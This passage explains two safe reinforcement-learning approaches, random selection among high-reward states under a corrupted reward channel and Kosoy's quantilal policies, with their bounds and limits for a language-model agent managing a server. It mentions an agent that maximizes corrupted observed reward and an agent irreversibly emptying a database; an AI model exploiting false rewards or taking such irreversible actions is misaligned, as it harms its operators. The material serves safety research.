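*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes a different way to act for a long time while choosing only once. Its simplest agent moves at random until it has visited every state of its environment. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that at most m out of S states display a false reward, and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have an observed reward of δ or more. The random pick is then a corrupt state with probability at most m/((1 − δ)·S). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/S), and the average reward per step falls short of the best possible by at most

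1 − (1 − √(m/S))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the shortfall is at most about 0.06, however long the agent runs. Under the same conditions, the shortfall of an agent that maximizes observed reward can be almost total.

In most tasks, an agent cannot earn its reward by standing still. The paper explains that picking at random among high-reward policies can fail in these tasks. If many routes lead into and out of one corrupt state, nearly all the top policies may get their reward from it, so a random choice among them only varies the route. The general version therefore looks for policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, picks one of those states at random and follows the policy that belongs to it. The paper describes this agent as impractical because it would have to evaluate every policy that depends only on the current state.

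Even the simple agent is a poor model for a server, because it visits every state once before choosing. In one of those states the database is empty, and the agent could not undo that. Its guarantee suits settings where a false reward wastes time but does no lasting damage.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's *quantilal* policies limit harm over time without requiring the agent to make one choice and keep to it. They operate in a finite Markov decision process, where an agent moves among a finite number of states and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Every state has a visible reward and may also have a hidden penalty, which is never negative. A reference policy, such as a human operator's, serves as the base distribution, and all that is known about the penalty is that it averages at most 1 under this policy.

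Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let Z_ref(s) be the same share for the reference policy. The quantilal policy has the best guaranteed result when an adversary chooses the penalty. The adversary will put all of it on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor, so the policy maximizes

expected reward − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_ref(s),

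where η sets how much the penalty counts.

The ratio now applies to the time spent in each state rather than to each choice, which solves the problem of chains. If the operator spends one ten-billionth of the time in the state "main volume empty", a policy with a maximum ratio of 100 spends at most one hundred-millionth of the time there, even if reaching it takes five rare steps.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time if each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computing the policy is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The policy depends only on the current state, but unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it usually has to choose actions at random.

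The hidden penalty must depend on the state alone and add up over time, so the state has to record everything that matters for harm. In the trading example, the state would have to include the whole sequence of past trades. A language model's next command can depend on the entire transcript, and if every possible transcript is a state, the number of states grows exponentially with transcript length. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states is then impractical. A company could instead describe its server coarsely, by which backups exist and which databases are intact, and let the agent plan over those few states. It would need reliable estimates of how each command changes the state and how often its administrators' commands lead to each state.
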